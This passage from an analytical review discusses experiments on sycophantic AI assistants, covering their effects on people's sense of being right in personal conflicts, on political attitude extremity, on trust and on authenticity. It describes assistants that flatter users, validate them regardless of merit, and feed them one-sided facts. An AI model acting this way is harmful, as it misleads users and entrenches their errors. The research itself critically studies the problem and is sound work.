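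People slightly preferred the assistant that took their side. In the live chat, users gave the agreeing assistant an average quality rating of 5.8 out of 7, and the disapproving one about 5.3, even though it argued against them throughout. This result is relevant to another of Meng's concerns, that less sycophantic assistants might seem less empathetic and less usable. The drop in ratings was modest for an assistant much harsher than most companies would want to sell.

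A friendly tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that what matters is "what the AI tells you about your actions", according to Fortune (2026). Warmth did seem to raise moral trust in the disapproving reply by about 0.4 points, with no similar increase for the agreeing reply. A warm tone could therefore probably make an assistant's criticism easier to accept, but making a sycophantic assistant sound colder would probably not protect users.

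Cheng and colleagues concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Their results held when they controlled for age, gender, personality and familiarity with AI. People with more favourable attitudes to AI felt more in the right after an agreeing reply in the style experiment, but not in the live chat. However, all the participants were in the United States, and samples of 800 can easily miss moderate differences between kinds of people.

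### Why the live chat moved people less

Calculated roughly from the published percentages, ratings of feeling in the right were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in all three experiments for people who heard that they were right. The groups that heard disapproval differed more, at about 3.3 in the style experiment, 3.6 in the label experiment and 4.1 in the live chat. So the effect shrank mainly because disapproval lowered people's ratings less when the conflict was their own.

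Several differences may explain this. Someone who imagines being the expectant father knows only what the story says and has no past with the sister-in-law and no pride at stake, while someone who actually left a sibling out of a party knows the whole history and has probably already formed a view. The disapproving replies to the imagined conflicts also used arguments that Reddit readers had found convincing, whereas the assistant in the live chat had to build its case from the user's side of the story. For the live chat, the researchers had also chosen quarrels in which either side might have a point.

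The instructions probably affected willingness to repair too, because the assistant could not recommend an apology unless the user asked about one. Some of the quarrels may also have been over long before, leaving little to repair. The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference contributed.

Willingness to repair also varied with the kind of quarrel. In the live chat, people who recalled excluding someone scored 0.67 points higher than people who recalled meddling in someone else's business. This gap was larger than the 0.49-point gap between people who talked to the agreeing assistant and people who talked to the disapproving one.

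The live chat experiment still better reflects ordinary use, because people had a stake in the answer and could argue back. However, the researchers questioned them right after a single conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

### Knowing that the adviser is a machine

In the label experiment, people who believed a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher, its writer's competence 0.56 points higher and its writer's morals 1.09 points higher. They were also more inclined to come back for advice. The label had no significant effect on how much the reply changed their opinion of themselves. Agreement seemed to affect people just as much when they were told that an AI had written the reply, even though they trusted it less.

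This may be because a reply supplies reasons that people can use however much they trust its source. For example, one of the agreeing replies told the expectant father that he had tried to be considerate, and he can use that thought to defend himself. People may also accept a welcome conclusion without asking where it came from, much as Fogg and Nass's participants enjoyed compliments they knew had no basis.

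The label experiment can't show that the effects were exactly equal. The style experiment was about the same size, and its data couldn't rule out a difference of roughly half a point between the effects of warm and plain agreement. The label experiment was probably about as precise.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, compared a plain "AI" label with more direct warnings about flattery. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the agreeing assistant from the live chat. Some saw no banner above the chat. Others saw one of three banners: the first stated that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

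The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two sycophancy warnings lowered moral trust by d = 0.16 to 0.18 and perceived objectivity by 0.11, and made people slightly less likely to return. People still felt just as understood and cared for as they did without a warning, felt about as much in the right, and were about as willing to make amends.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The sycophancy warnings reduced participants' feeling of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. These drops were not statistically significant, but they were almost as large as the drop in perceived objectivity, which was. The researchers had decided in advance to conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference only if the data ruled out a benefit of 0.15, and for feeling in the right, the data allow a benefit of up to about 0.2. The evidence against a meaningful benefit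 is firmer for willingness to repair, which the most severe banner could have increased by at most 0.09. It may be safer to conclude that any effects of banners like these are small.

### Objectivity and the other person's side

In the label experiment, people who saw the adviser as more objective were also more affected by its agreement. They felt more strongly that they were in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that flattery is more harmful when it looks like a neutral opinion.

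The data also fit a different explanation. The researchers asked people how objective the adviser was only after they had read its reply, and anyone who found the reply convincing would be likely to call the adviser objective. To distinguish between the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary how objective the adviser seemed while keeping the advice the same.

The live chat suggests that people are bad at noticing when an assistant is biased in their favour. In their written comments, 7% of those who had talked to the agreeing assistant described it as objective, fair or unbiased, compared with 8% for the disapproving one. Few people mentioned the subject, so this is only a rough check. But both assistants' verdicts were fixed before the conversation began, so hardly anyone should have called either one unbiased.

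Cheng and colleagues also found that the agreeing assistant raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the disapproving assistant did. In the wedding example, it would discuss the user's hurt feelings at length but not why the friend had forgotten the birthday. Earlier research had found that people who focus on themselves are less inclined to make amends, so this omission might explain part of the effect.

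Leaving out the other person is probably not the whole explanation. The agreeing reply to the expectant father mentioned his sister-in-law and called it normal for her to be upset after her loss. If that omission were essential, replies like this should have had little effect, but agreement had its largest effects in the style experiment, which used this reply. The researchers also did not vary the verdict and the other person's perspective separately. It would be useful to test an assistant that tells users they are right and then describes the quarrel from the other person's side.

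### Agreement or criticism?

The figures from these three experiments all compare people's responses to an approving assistant with their responses to a disapproving one. The experiments had no neutral assistant and no group without advice, and the researchers did not ask people how right they felt before the reply. It is therefore hard to tell which assistant changed people's minds.

In the live chat, people ended up at about 5.1 after agreement and 4.1 after disapproval. If they had started at 5, the difference came almost entirely from disapproval making them doubt themselves, and if they had started at 4, it came almost entirely from agreement making them more self-righteous. The results fit both explanations equally well, although journalists have mostly reported the second.

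Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This is believable, since a user who announces a plan to skip a wedding and gets help wording the text message will reasonably assume that the assistant has no objection. The annotators who sorted replies in the model comparison also struggled to tell neutral replies from implicit approval.

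If neutral replies reassure people almost as much as agreeing ones, most of the gap measured in the experiments comes from disapproval. Making assistants neutral would then do little to restore people's willingness to apologise, and developers would have to build assistants that tell users when they are wrong.

Disapproval is a sensible comparison for the imagined conflicts. If Reddit was right about the four posters, a good adviser would have criticised them, and the experiments estimate what users lose when a model doesn't. The comparison doesn't work for the live chat, where nobody had established who was at fault and the researchers assigned the assistant's verdict at random. Some of the people the assistant sided with presumably were right, so agreeing with them was not sycophantic in the sense of being unwarranted. The assistant told others that they had behaved unacceptably when they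 may have done nothing wrong, and an apology from them would not obviously be a better outcome.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a later study of 1,099 people that did use a neutral assistant. In that study, agreement did not make users blame the other person more. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but it is a reason not to assume that the whole effect they found comes from agreement.

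The same problem affects the ratings of the assistants. People said they were 13% more likely to return to the agreeing assistant than to one that had told them eight times that they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues infer that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy. They may be right, but few companies are choosing between these two kinds of assistant, and the live-chat experiment doesn't show how many users a company would lose by offering something in between.

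## Experiments on political and policy opinions

Experiments on political opinions can separate the effect of agreement from the effect of disapproval. Cheng and colleagues could not do this because they had no control group. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues had some people talk to a chatbot about politics and a control group talk to it about cats and dogs.

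A conversation can affect a political opinion in several ways. Suppose someone rates her support for gun control at 70 out of 100. Afterwards she might hold the view more strongly, either by moving to 80 or by staying at 70 and feeling surer. Her support might instead fall to 60 or even 30. Or she might become less willing to reconsider her view, and next week dismiss an argument she would have listened to before.

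Someone who moved from 70 to 30 would have switched sides without becoming more or less extreme, because both numbers are 20 points from the scale's midpoint of 50.

### Agreement, disagreement and a chat about pets

In the first of the three experiments described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 participants in the United States each had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a sycophantic assistant instructed to validate and affirm their perspective, a second with a challenging assistant, and a third with the default assistant. The control group discussed pets. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were.

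The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5, and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In each experiment the researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans fairly even.

Talking to the sycophantic assistant increased how extreme people's attitudes were by 2.68 percentage points and how certain they were by 4.04, according to figures quoted by Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The challenging assistant lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and also lowered certainty.

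This makes it more plausible that agreement also accounts for part of the effect in the conflict experiments. We can't tell how large a part, because agreement may affect people's views on abortion quite differently from their views of their own behaviour at Christmas.

The effects are small. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rise of 2.68 points would take someone from 80 to about 83. The experiments measured the effect of one brief conversation, so they can't show whether it would keep growing over many conversations or level off after the first few.

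The default version of GPT-4o did not significantly increase the extremity of participants' views, although the researchers had expected an ordinary assistant to behave like a sycophantic one. Default assistants may be more even-handed about gun control than about a user's personal life, where the evidence for sycophancy is strongest.

Explaining a political view for several minutes might strengthen it whatever the chatbot replies, and the control group can't be used to test this because they chatted about pets. But the default group discussed gun control and did not become significantly more extreme. This suggests that discussing the topic was not enough to make people more extreme, although a small effect could go undetected in a group of about 270 people.

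### One-sided facts and warm words

An assistant that takes a user's side usually both tells the user that their view is reasonable and gives reasons for holding it. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment, with 1,183 people. They divided both the sycophantic and the challenging assistants into versions that gave facts about the topic and versions that only validated or disagreed. They used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, so the result does not depend on one company's model.

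When the assistants gave facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the challenging one. When the assistants gave no facts, the two groups did not differ significantly. Enjoyment depended on whether the assistant validated the user. The researchers concluded that one-sided facts make people more extreme and more certain in their views, while validation makes them enjoy the conversation more.

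For example, a supporter of gun control might hear about deaths from firearms while an opponent hears about people who used a gun to defend themselves. Even if every fact were true, the two would end up further apart. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains formally how a user can become more certain in this way without getting closer to the truth.

This experiment compared sycophantic assistants with challenging ones, so some of the gap probably came from facts that challenged people's views. A safer conclusion is that facts moved attitudes in whichever direction they supported. The experiment found no difference between the versions without facts, but validation could still have an effect on opinions that was too small for it to detect.

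Still, the finding fits what Cheng and colleagues saw when they varied tone, which had no detectable effect on how right people felt.

### Which chatbot looks biased

Both the sycophantic and the challenging assistants were designed to be one-sided, but participants saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. In the conflict experiments, the few people who mentioned objectivity described both assistants as objective about equally often. People may be quicker to suspect bias in politics than in advice about a personal conflict.

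The pattern has a fairly innocent explanation. Someone who sincerely believes that the evidence favours gun control will expect an unbiased source to agree, so an assistant that agrees seems accurate to them and one that challenges them seems biased. The problem is that an opponent of gun control, talking to the same assistant with the same instructions, also judges it accurate when it agrees and biased when it doesn't.

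*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people found a chatbot less persuasive when the researchers had led them to see it as biased (d = −0.31 for the stronger of two treatments). They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (d = −0.20). In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, assistants that challenged people's opinions made those opinions less extreme even though people suspected the assistants of bias. The effect might have been larger if people had trusted them.

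The sycophantic assistants also led participants to rate themselves more favourably against the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy. These ratings had little to do with abortion or immigration, so approval of people's political opinions seems to have improved their opinion of themselves. Earlier researchers used similar self-enhancement to explain why flattery works, but here a conversation about politics was enough to produce it.

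### An assistant that puts accuracy first

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a more realistic alternative to an assistant that argues with users whatever they believe. They made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini:

- The accuracy-first assistant had instructions to judge claims on their merits, correct mistakes directly and hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change.
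- The default assistant had no added instructions.
- The mildly sycophantic assistant led with agreement and raised any concerns gently.
- The strongly sycophantic assistant agreed even when it had doubts, and was never to tell users that they were wrong.

Naveed and Fain first used published benchmarks to check that the four versions behaved differently. They then had 200 people in the United States discuss three statements with one of the versions: that social media companies should moderate content more strongly, that a four-day working week should become the standard, and that governments should ban single-use plastics. The table combines results from both stages.

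| | Accuracy-first | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarks* | | | | |
| Validated the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Cleared both sides of a conflict | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Gave a correct answer after repeated challenges | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| *Discussions with users* | | | | |
| Opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
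| Opinion moved away from neutral | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

On three sets of questions about philosophy, politics and language research, the default assistant sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. In all 30 tasks in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, that study's default assistant was also more likely to agree with users than to disagree, and more likely to flatter than to criticise. On the paired conflicts, however, GPT-5.4-mini cleared both sides of blame about half as often as the older models did in the original ELEPHANT tests.

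People liked the accuracy-first assistant least. They gave it 3.66 out of 5 for treating their viewpoint respectfully, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They rated it 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26. After adjustment for topic and starting opinions, it scored 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than the other three versions on respect and satisfaction.

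The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default on any of these ratings, so a company that made its assistant even more agreeable might gain nothing in user approval. But the default already scored well above 4 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. With about 50 people per version, the study could also easily have missed a difference of 0.2 points.

Naveed and Fain call the low ratings for the more accurate assistant an "accuracy-approval gap". The phrase could mislead, because they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. Whether a four-day week should become the standard has no correct answer, so users who discussed it with the accuracy-first assistant got its objections without seeing the benefit of its accuracy. They might have rated it differently if it had just saved them from an expensive mistake.

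The assistants also differed in more than how much they agreed with people. The accuracy-first assistant had instructions to skip unnecessary praise, keep its replies brief, and point out flawed assumptions even when nobody had asked, while the sycophantic versions had instructions to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have disliked the disagreement, the way it was expressed, or both.

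### Opinions and confidence

People rated the four assistants differently but changed their opinions about equally often with each, in roughly 37% of discussions. This figure counts any move on a five-point scale running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so someone who becomes a stronger supporter of a plastics ban is counted the same as someone who turns against it.

The direction of the changes did vary. Compared with the default, the accuracy-first assistant moved people about a third of a step towards disagreeing with the statements. All three statements propose stricter rules or a new standard, so if most participants started out in favour, an assistant that raised objections would produce this shift. The shift doesn't necessarily mean that people's views became better founded.

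The accuracy-first assistant also seems to have strengthened fewer opinions. People moved away from the neutral point in 19.0% of discussions with it, compared with 28.3% with the default. With about 150 discussions per version, the difference falls just short of statistical significance, even before accounting for most people having contributed three discussions each.

Average confidence rose after conversations with every assistant, by 0.38 points overall on a five-point scale, and the size of the rise did not differ significantly between assistants. The clearest difference was in how often confidence fell, which happened almost four times as often with the accuracy-first assistant as with the default. The adjusted odds of a fall were about five times as high.

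This result is suggestive but rests on few cases, roughly 21 discussions against 5. The direct comparison between the two versions was statistically significant, but the overall test across all four was not quite significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they examined (p = 0.056). The results for the strongly sycophantic assistant also don't fit the simplest explanation, that agreement protects people from doubt. If it did, confidence should have fallen least often with that version, but it fell in 9.7% of discussions, more often than with the default. Perhaps some users noticed that the assistant agreed with whatever they wrote, or the difference could be due to chance.

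A fall in confidence can be justified. For example, a person who is extremely confident about content moderation after reading two headlines has good reason to become less confident. This study's measures cannot distinguish healthy doubt from cases where an assistant talked someone out of a sound opinion.

### Feedback on emails

Naveed and Fain ran a second study on a task where criticism should be useful. They asked 198 other people to write two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a draft on their own, got at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four assistants, and revised the draft. The assistants could comment on a draft but not rewrite it. A separate model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then graded the drafts from 0 to 5 with no information about which assistant had given the feedback.

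The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and final quality did not differ significantly between assistants. These data are precise enough to rule out an advantage of more than about 0.2 points for any of the other versions over the default. People added about 15 words after feedback from the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but the extra words did not lead to better grades.

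Sycophancy did no visible harm on this task, but the task was easy. Almost two thirds of the participants described their English writing as advanced, and a complaint about headphones leaves few serious errors for an assistant to overlook. All four versions were also told to give feedback on clarity, grammar and completeness, which probably narrowed the differences between them. A flattering assistant could do more harm when a draft has serious flaws, as a weak business plan does.

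### Ten minutes on feminism

In the experiments so far, people typed their messages. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues studied spoken conversations with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. They asked 616 people, sampled to match the UK population by sex and politics, to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far).

Most participants then talked for about ten minutes with one of three versions of the assistant. One had no assigned position, one had instructions to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, and one had instructions to maintain that it had gone too far. None had instructions to persuade anyone. The control group recorded a short statement of their views. This is a better comparison than a chat about pets because the control group also had to put their opinions into words.

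All three versions of the assistant changed people's opinions. Relative to the control group, the version assigned the position that feminism had not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points towards that position, and the version assigned the opposite position moved them 0.38 points the other way. The version with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points in the feminist direction, with larger shifts among those who had disagreed with feminism at the start.

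Frantzi and colleagues then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify each transcript as sycophantic or not. A conversation counted as sycophantic if the assistant reinforced the user's opinion without really challenging it, either by agreeing or by softening its objections until they were negligible. Gemini classified 98% of conversations with the unassigned version as sycophantic, and 87% of those with each of the other two.

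People in sycophantic conversations felt that the assistant shared their views more, enjoyed the conversation more and found the assistant more persuasive. But sycophancy was not associated with how much their opinions changed.

The null result doesn't show that sycophancy has no influence on opinions, because the researchers did not assign sycophancy to some conversations and withhold it from others. GPT-4o was sycophantic in almost every conversation, and the few exceptions probably differed in other ways. For instance, the user may have held a view that was hard for the assistant to accommodate. If the groups were about equal in size, only around 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy, and about three of those came from the version with no assigned position.

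The estimate is imprecise because there are so few exceptions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.4 points, so the true effect could be as large as that of telling the assistant to argue that feminism has gone too far.

The estimate also measures only whether sycophancy pushed everyone in the same direction on feminism. An assistant that agrees with whoever is talking should push supporters one way and critics the other, and these effects would largely cancel out. Frantzi and colleagues checked whether the association depended on people's starting opinions, which could reveal such a pattern, and found nothing statistically significant. If anything, sycophantic conversations were associated with slightly less division between supporters and critics. This is some evidence against entrenchment, but it depends on the same 40 or so unusual conversations as the estimate.

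The study shows that a pleasant, accommodating assistant can still change people's minds. When GPT-4o was assigned no position, it validated nearly everyone but still moved opinions towards feminism. The researchers don't rule out that some participants just felt a pro-feminist answer was more acceptable after ten minutes on the subject.

The "poker face" in the title refers to how the assistant handled a position it defended badly. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it responded to the reasons given by 92% of the users who agreed with it, but only about a quarter of those who disagreed. It also hedged and changed the subject more often. Users found it about as persuasive as the other versions, even though it changed their opinions less than the version that argued the opposite.

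### Why the studies differ

Rathje and colleagues found that sycophancy strengthened opinions, while the other two studies found no clear effect. Differences in what each study could detect explain much of this contrast.

A rise of 2.68 points on a scale of 100 is about a tenth of a step on a five-point scale, equivalent to one person in ten moving a whole step. Rathje and colleagues had thousands of participants to help them detect an effect that small. Naveed and Fain had 200, and mostly compared sycophantic assistants with a default assistant that was already agreeable. Their results were in the same direction as the larger study's, with opinions moving away from neutral less after participants used the assistant most willing to disagree.

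The studies also use "sycophancy" for different behaviours. In the political experiments, the sycophantic assistants sided with the user's opinion and, in some versions, backed it with facts. In many of the conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro classed as sycophantic, the assistant argued for a fixed position while praising the user's insight. That is closer to validation alone. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, validation alone also made conversations more enjoyable but did not detectably make opinions more extreme.

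On this reading, the studies largely agree that an assistant's arguments affect opinions, while its treatment of the user affects ratings. The spoken conversations partly support this. The version that shifted opinions most introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations, more than the other two. But the version with no assigned position used evidence least, in 73% of conversations, and shifted opinions about as much as the one that held that feminism had gone too far. The experiment did not randomly assign the use of evidence, and there may be more familiar arguments on the feminist side.

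The studies also covered different topics. Many Americans treat gun control and abortion as part of their political identity, but few feel that way about the length of the working week. No study here tested both kinds of topic with the same assistants and the same scale, so it is unknown whether agreement has more effect on opinions tied to political identity.

### Willingness to reconsider

None of the three studies directly measured whether people became less willing to reconsider their views. Certainty is a reasonable stand-in, but a person can be very sure of something and still listen to objections. Naveed and Fain asked participants whether the assistant had encouraged them to consider other viewpoints, but this describes the assistant's behaviour rather than the user's.

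In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants consistently preferred sycophantic assistants to challenging ones and chose to interact with them. Someone who always picks the agreeable assistant will encounter fewer reasons to reconsider their views, however open-minded they are. But these experiments, like the conflict experiments, compared two extremes.

A better test is how people respond when they next meet someone who disagrees. Song and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot with an opinion and then discuss the issue online with another person (*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*). People whose chatbot had opposed their view were significantly more likely to shift their stance in the later discussion. Those whose chatbot had reinforced their view expressed more agreement with their human partner than other participants.

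Someone worried about echo chambers would not expect the second finding. People seem to have copied the chatbot's agreeable manner when they talked to someone else, but they were less likely to shift their stance than people who had met opposition. The first finding does not show that a reinforcing chatbot makes people less open to other views, because the opposing chatbot may have made people more open, or its arguments may have raised doubts that surfaced only later.

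It is also unclear how long any of these changes last. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people discussed politics with chatbots that represented either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. People were most satisfied, and most willing to have a similar discussion again, when a chatbot from their own party agreed with them. Agreement from the other party's chatbot was less satisfying, so people were responding to the chatbot's party as well as its agreement.

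Nearly all the differences in political attitudes between the groups had disappeared by a second survey. The only one left was that people whose own side's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own views than did people whose side's chatbot had agreed with them.

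## Experiments that separate praise from agreement

The sycophantic chatbots in the political experiments usually sided with the user and spoke warmly, and sometimes also supplied facts in the user's favour. This combination makes it hard to tell which behaviour people respond to, as Naveed and Fain found with their unpopular accuracy-first assistant.

One way to separate praise from agreement is to keep the tone the same and vary only the agreement, as in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. This isolates the effect of agreement but can't show what praise adds. To test both, researchers need four assistants: one that praises and agrees, one that only praises, one that only agrees, and one that does neither. This design can also show whether praise works differently when it comes with agreement. For example, a friend's compliment may seem generous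 when the friend also tells you that you're wrong, but self-interested when the friend agrees with everything you say.

Measures of sycophancy can also confuse the two. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote human replies to show that the writer had listened, partly by putting points more positively. Almost all the rewritten replies then counted as validating or more positive, which raised their social sycophancy scores. An assistant can therefore score higher just because it sounds attentive.

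### Four chatbots on driverless cars

Sun and Wang used the four-way design in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They had 224 people in the United States chat with GPT-4o about driverless cars, for just under six minutes on average. They chose the topic because opinions on it were almost evenly split. In an earlier test with 101 people, 45% were positive and 40% negative.

The assistant began every conversation with a neutral overview of benefits and risks and asked for the user's opinion. The adapting versions then took the user's side, giving supporters only benefits and sceptics only risks, while the balanced versions kept presenting both. One version of each kind was complimentary and was told to be warm and use phrases like "That's an excellent point!" The other was neutral and was told to sound professional and avoid praise and emotion. All four versions drew on the same background material.

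Afterwards, people rated how artificial and insincere the assistant seemed, and whether it was pretending in order to please them. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to measure perceived authenticity. The table gives the averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Perceived authenticity | Adapted to the user's view | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

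Agreement made the complimentary assistant seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. Praise made the assistant seem less authentic when it agreed with the user and more authentic when it stayed balanced. If researchers had compared only an assistant that praised and agreed with one that was neutral and balanced, they would have found authenticity ratings of 3.55 and 3.71, and might have concluded that sycophancy hardly matters.

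The 0.48-point gap between the two complimentary assistants is small, about a third of a standard deviation, and the gap between the two neutral ones is smaller still. Judging by the published standard errors, neither gap would be statistically significant on its own. Sun and Wang found that the effect of agreement depended significantly on tone, but this interaction accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings. The safest reading is that praise and agreement together seem less sincere than the effect of each alone would suggest.

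It is also unclear whether people noticed the difference in tone. They rated the complimentary assistants 4.97 out of 7 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang report this difference as statistically significant, but the standard errors they give imply that a gap of 0.16 could easily be chance. The gap was much larger in an earlier test with 98 people, at 5.22 against 4.52. Perhaps people rate GPT-4o as friendly even when it avoids compliments. If people barely noticed the difference, the experiment may understate the effect of praise, or the pattern in authenticity may be partly due to chance.

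The complimentary assistants were also more informal, as Sun and Wang acknowledge, so the effect may come from informality rather than praise. Every assistant began with a balanced overview, so users of the adapting versions could see them drop one side of the argument. An assistant that agreed from its first sentence might have aroused less suspicion.

Cheng and colleagues found something similar with imagined conflicts, which is one reason to take the pattern seriously. Warmth seemed to raise people's moral trust in a reply that criticised them, but not in one that took their side. In both experiments, friendliness helped most when the assistant wasn't also telling people what they wanted to hear.

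### Three routes to trust

Sun and Wang proposed three ways in which the assistant's behaviour could affect trust:

- **Irritation:** people resent feeling pushed towards an opinion, so an assistant that agrees with them should annoy them less.
- **Social presence:** compliments may make people feel that they are dealing with a social partner, and so trust the assistant more.
- **Authenticity:** people should trust an assistant more if it seems sincere.

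They measured people's cognitive trust (whether the assistant seemed reliable, informed and expert), their emotional trust (whether they expected it to respond caringly and would miss it) and whether they intended to keep using it.

The adapting assistants irritated people less, with an average score of 2.09 compared with 2.75 for the balanced ones. By reducing irritation, adapting raised cognitive trust by an estimated 0.25 points and intention to use the assistant by 0.15. The estimated effect on emotional trust was −0.01, with a confidence interval that included zero, although Sun and Wang count reduced irritation as a route to emotional trust too. People seem to have thought the assistant was more competent when it didn't contradict them, but they don't seem to have become fonder of it.

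Compliments raised people's sense that they were interacting with a social partner from 3.56 to 4.10 out of 7. They increased all three kinds of trust through this feeling, with the largest increase in emotional trust (0.27 points).

In the third route, adapting affected trust through authenticity, following the pattern in the table. It lowered trust when the assistant was complimentary and raised it when the assistant was neutral. Sun and Wang conclude that complimentary assistants lose trust by adapting and warn that neutral ones that adapt could manipulate people into trusting them too much.

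The first half of that conclusion goes further than the results, which show trust only by route, not as an average for each of the four groups. On a rough calculation from those figures, adapting lowered cognitive trust in the complimentary assistant by about 0.1 points by making it seem less authentic, but raised it by 0.25 points by avoiding irritation. These estimates come from separate analyses, so subtracting one from the other is crude. But people may well have found the assistant that flattered and agreed with them insincere and still trusted it at least as much as one that kept raising objections.

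The researchers also didn't vary irritation, social presence or authenticity directly. They measured all three in the same questionnaire as trust, so participants may have called an assistant sincere because they already trusted it.

People's written comments afterwards fit the idea that praise makes agreement easier to notice. Of those who used the complimentary, adapting assistant, 26 were sceptical of it, which is nearly half if the groups were about equal in size. One compared it to a "yes man" whom people stop taking seriously. Ten complained that its arguments were thin, so another possible explanation for the scepticism is that the compliments left less room to discuss cars.

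By contrast, a 26-year-old man who used the neutral, adapting version noticed that it agreed with him. He didn't think it was programmed to agree, and attributed the agreement to the "good points" he was making.

The neutral, adapting assistant also had the highest share of users whose opinion stayed the same or grew stronger, at 72.9%, compared with 57.1% for the neutral, balanced one. With groups of this size, that difference could be due to chance. The average change in opinion was, if anything, slightly larger with the balanced versions. The adapting assistants also gave one-sided arguments, the feature that had moved opinions in the political experiments, so their agreement went beyond expressing approval.

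### What onlookers see as sycophancy

Sun and Wang decided for themselves what to vary. Rehani and colleagues developed *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (March 2026) to find out which behaviours people group together as sycophantic. They collected definitions from research and five online dictionaries, then wrote 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour, with some help from ChatGPT. In the first of three studies, 291 people each read a conversation between a chatbot and someone under stress and rated the chatbot on every statement.

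The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds statements people tend to answer alike. They dropped some statements, brought back others that they thought important, and tested a shorter list on another 291 people. These people read conversations in which the chatbot either agreed with and flattered the user or challenged them. Eight statements survived, in three groups:

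- **Uncritical agreement:** the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, did not disagree and did not question the user's assumptions.
- **Obsequiousness:** it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- **Excitement:** it was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to engage with the user.

A third study with 295 people broadly confirmed these groups.

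Early versions of the scale also included statements about sincerity and naturalness, but Rehani and colleagues removed them because people's answers to them didn't relate consistently to their answers to the other statements. The scale therefore doesn't measure perceived authenticity, which is central to Sun and Wang's account. People may judge whether a chatbot seems sincere separately from whether it seems sycophantic.

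Readers could easily tell the two kinds of chatbot apart. On the full scale, the flattering ones averaged 4.09 out of 5 and the challenging ones 2.70 (d = 2.32). At that effect size, a random reader of a flattering conversation would give a higher score than a random reader of a challenging one about 95% of the time. In the replication, d fell to 1.57, or about 87%. The difference for excitement was much smaller, about 0.5 in both studies.

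This test made an effect easy to find because the researchers compared chatbots built to flatter with chatbots built to challenge. Most real assistants fall somewhere in between.

The next table shows how strongly each part of the scale correlated with readers' other opinions of the chatbot. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a perfect opposite. The first figure in each cell is from the second study and the other is from the replication.

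| | Trust | Quality of information | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 | 0.34, 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 | 0.09, −0.06 |
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Readers who saw a chatbot as obsequious trusted it less, and those who saw it as excited trusted it more. Agreement did not affect trust. The results were similar in both samples, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

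But these are only correlations. Rehani and colleagues assigned people to a flattering or a challenging conversation, but did not vary whether the chatbot was obsequious or merely excited. Someone who distrusts chatbots may see grovelling in a reply that another person finds polite. The wording of the statements also made some link with trust almost certain, because "excessive" flattery is a criticism and "enthusiastic" is usually a compliment.

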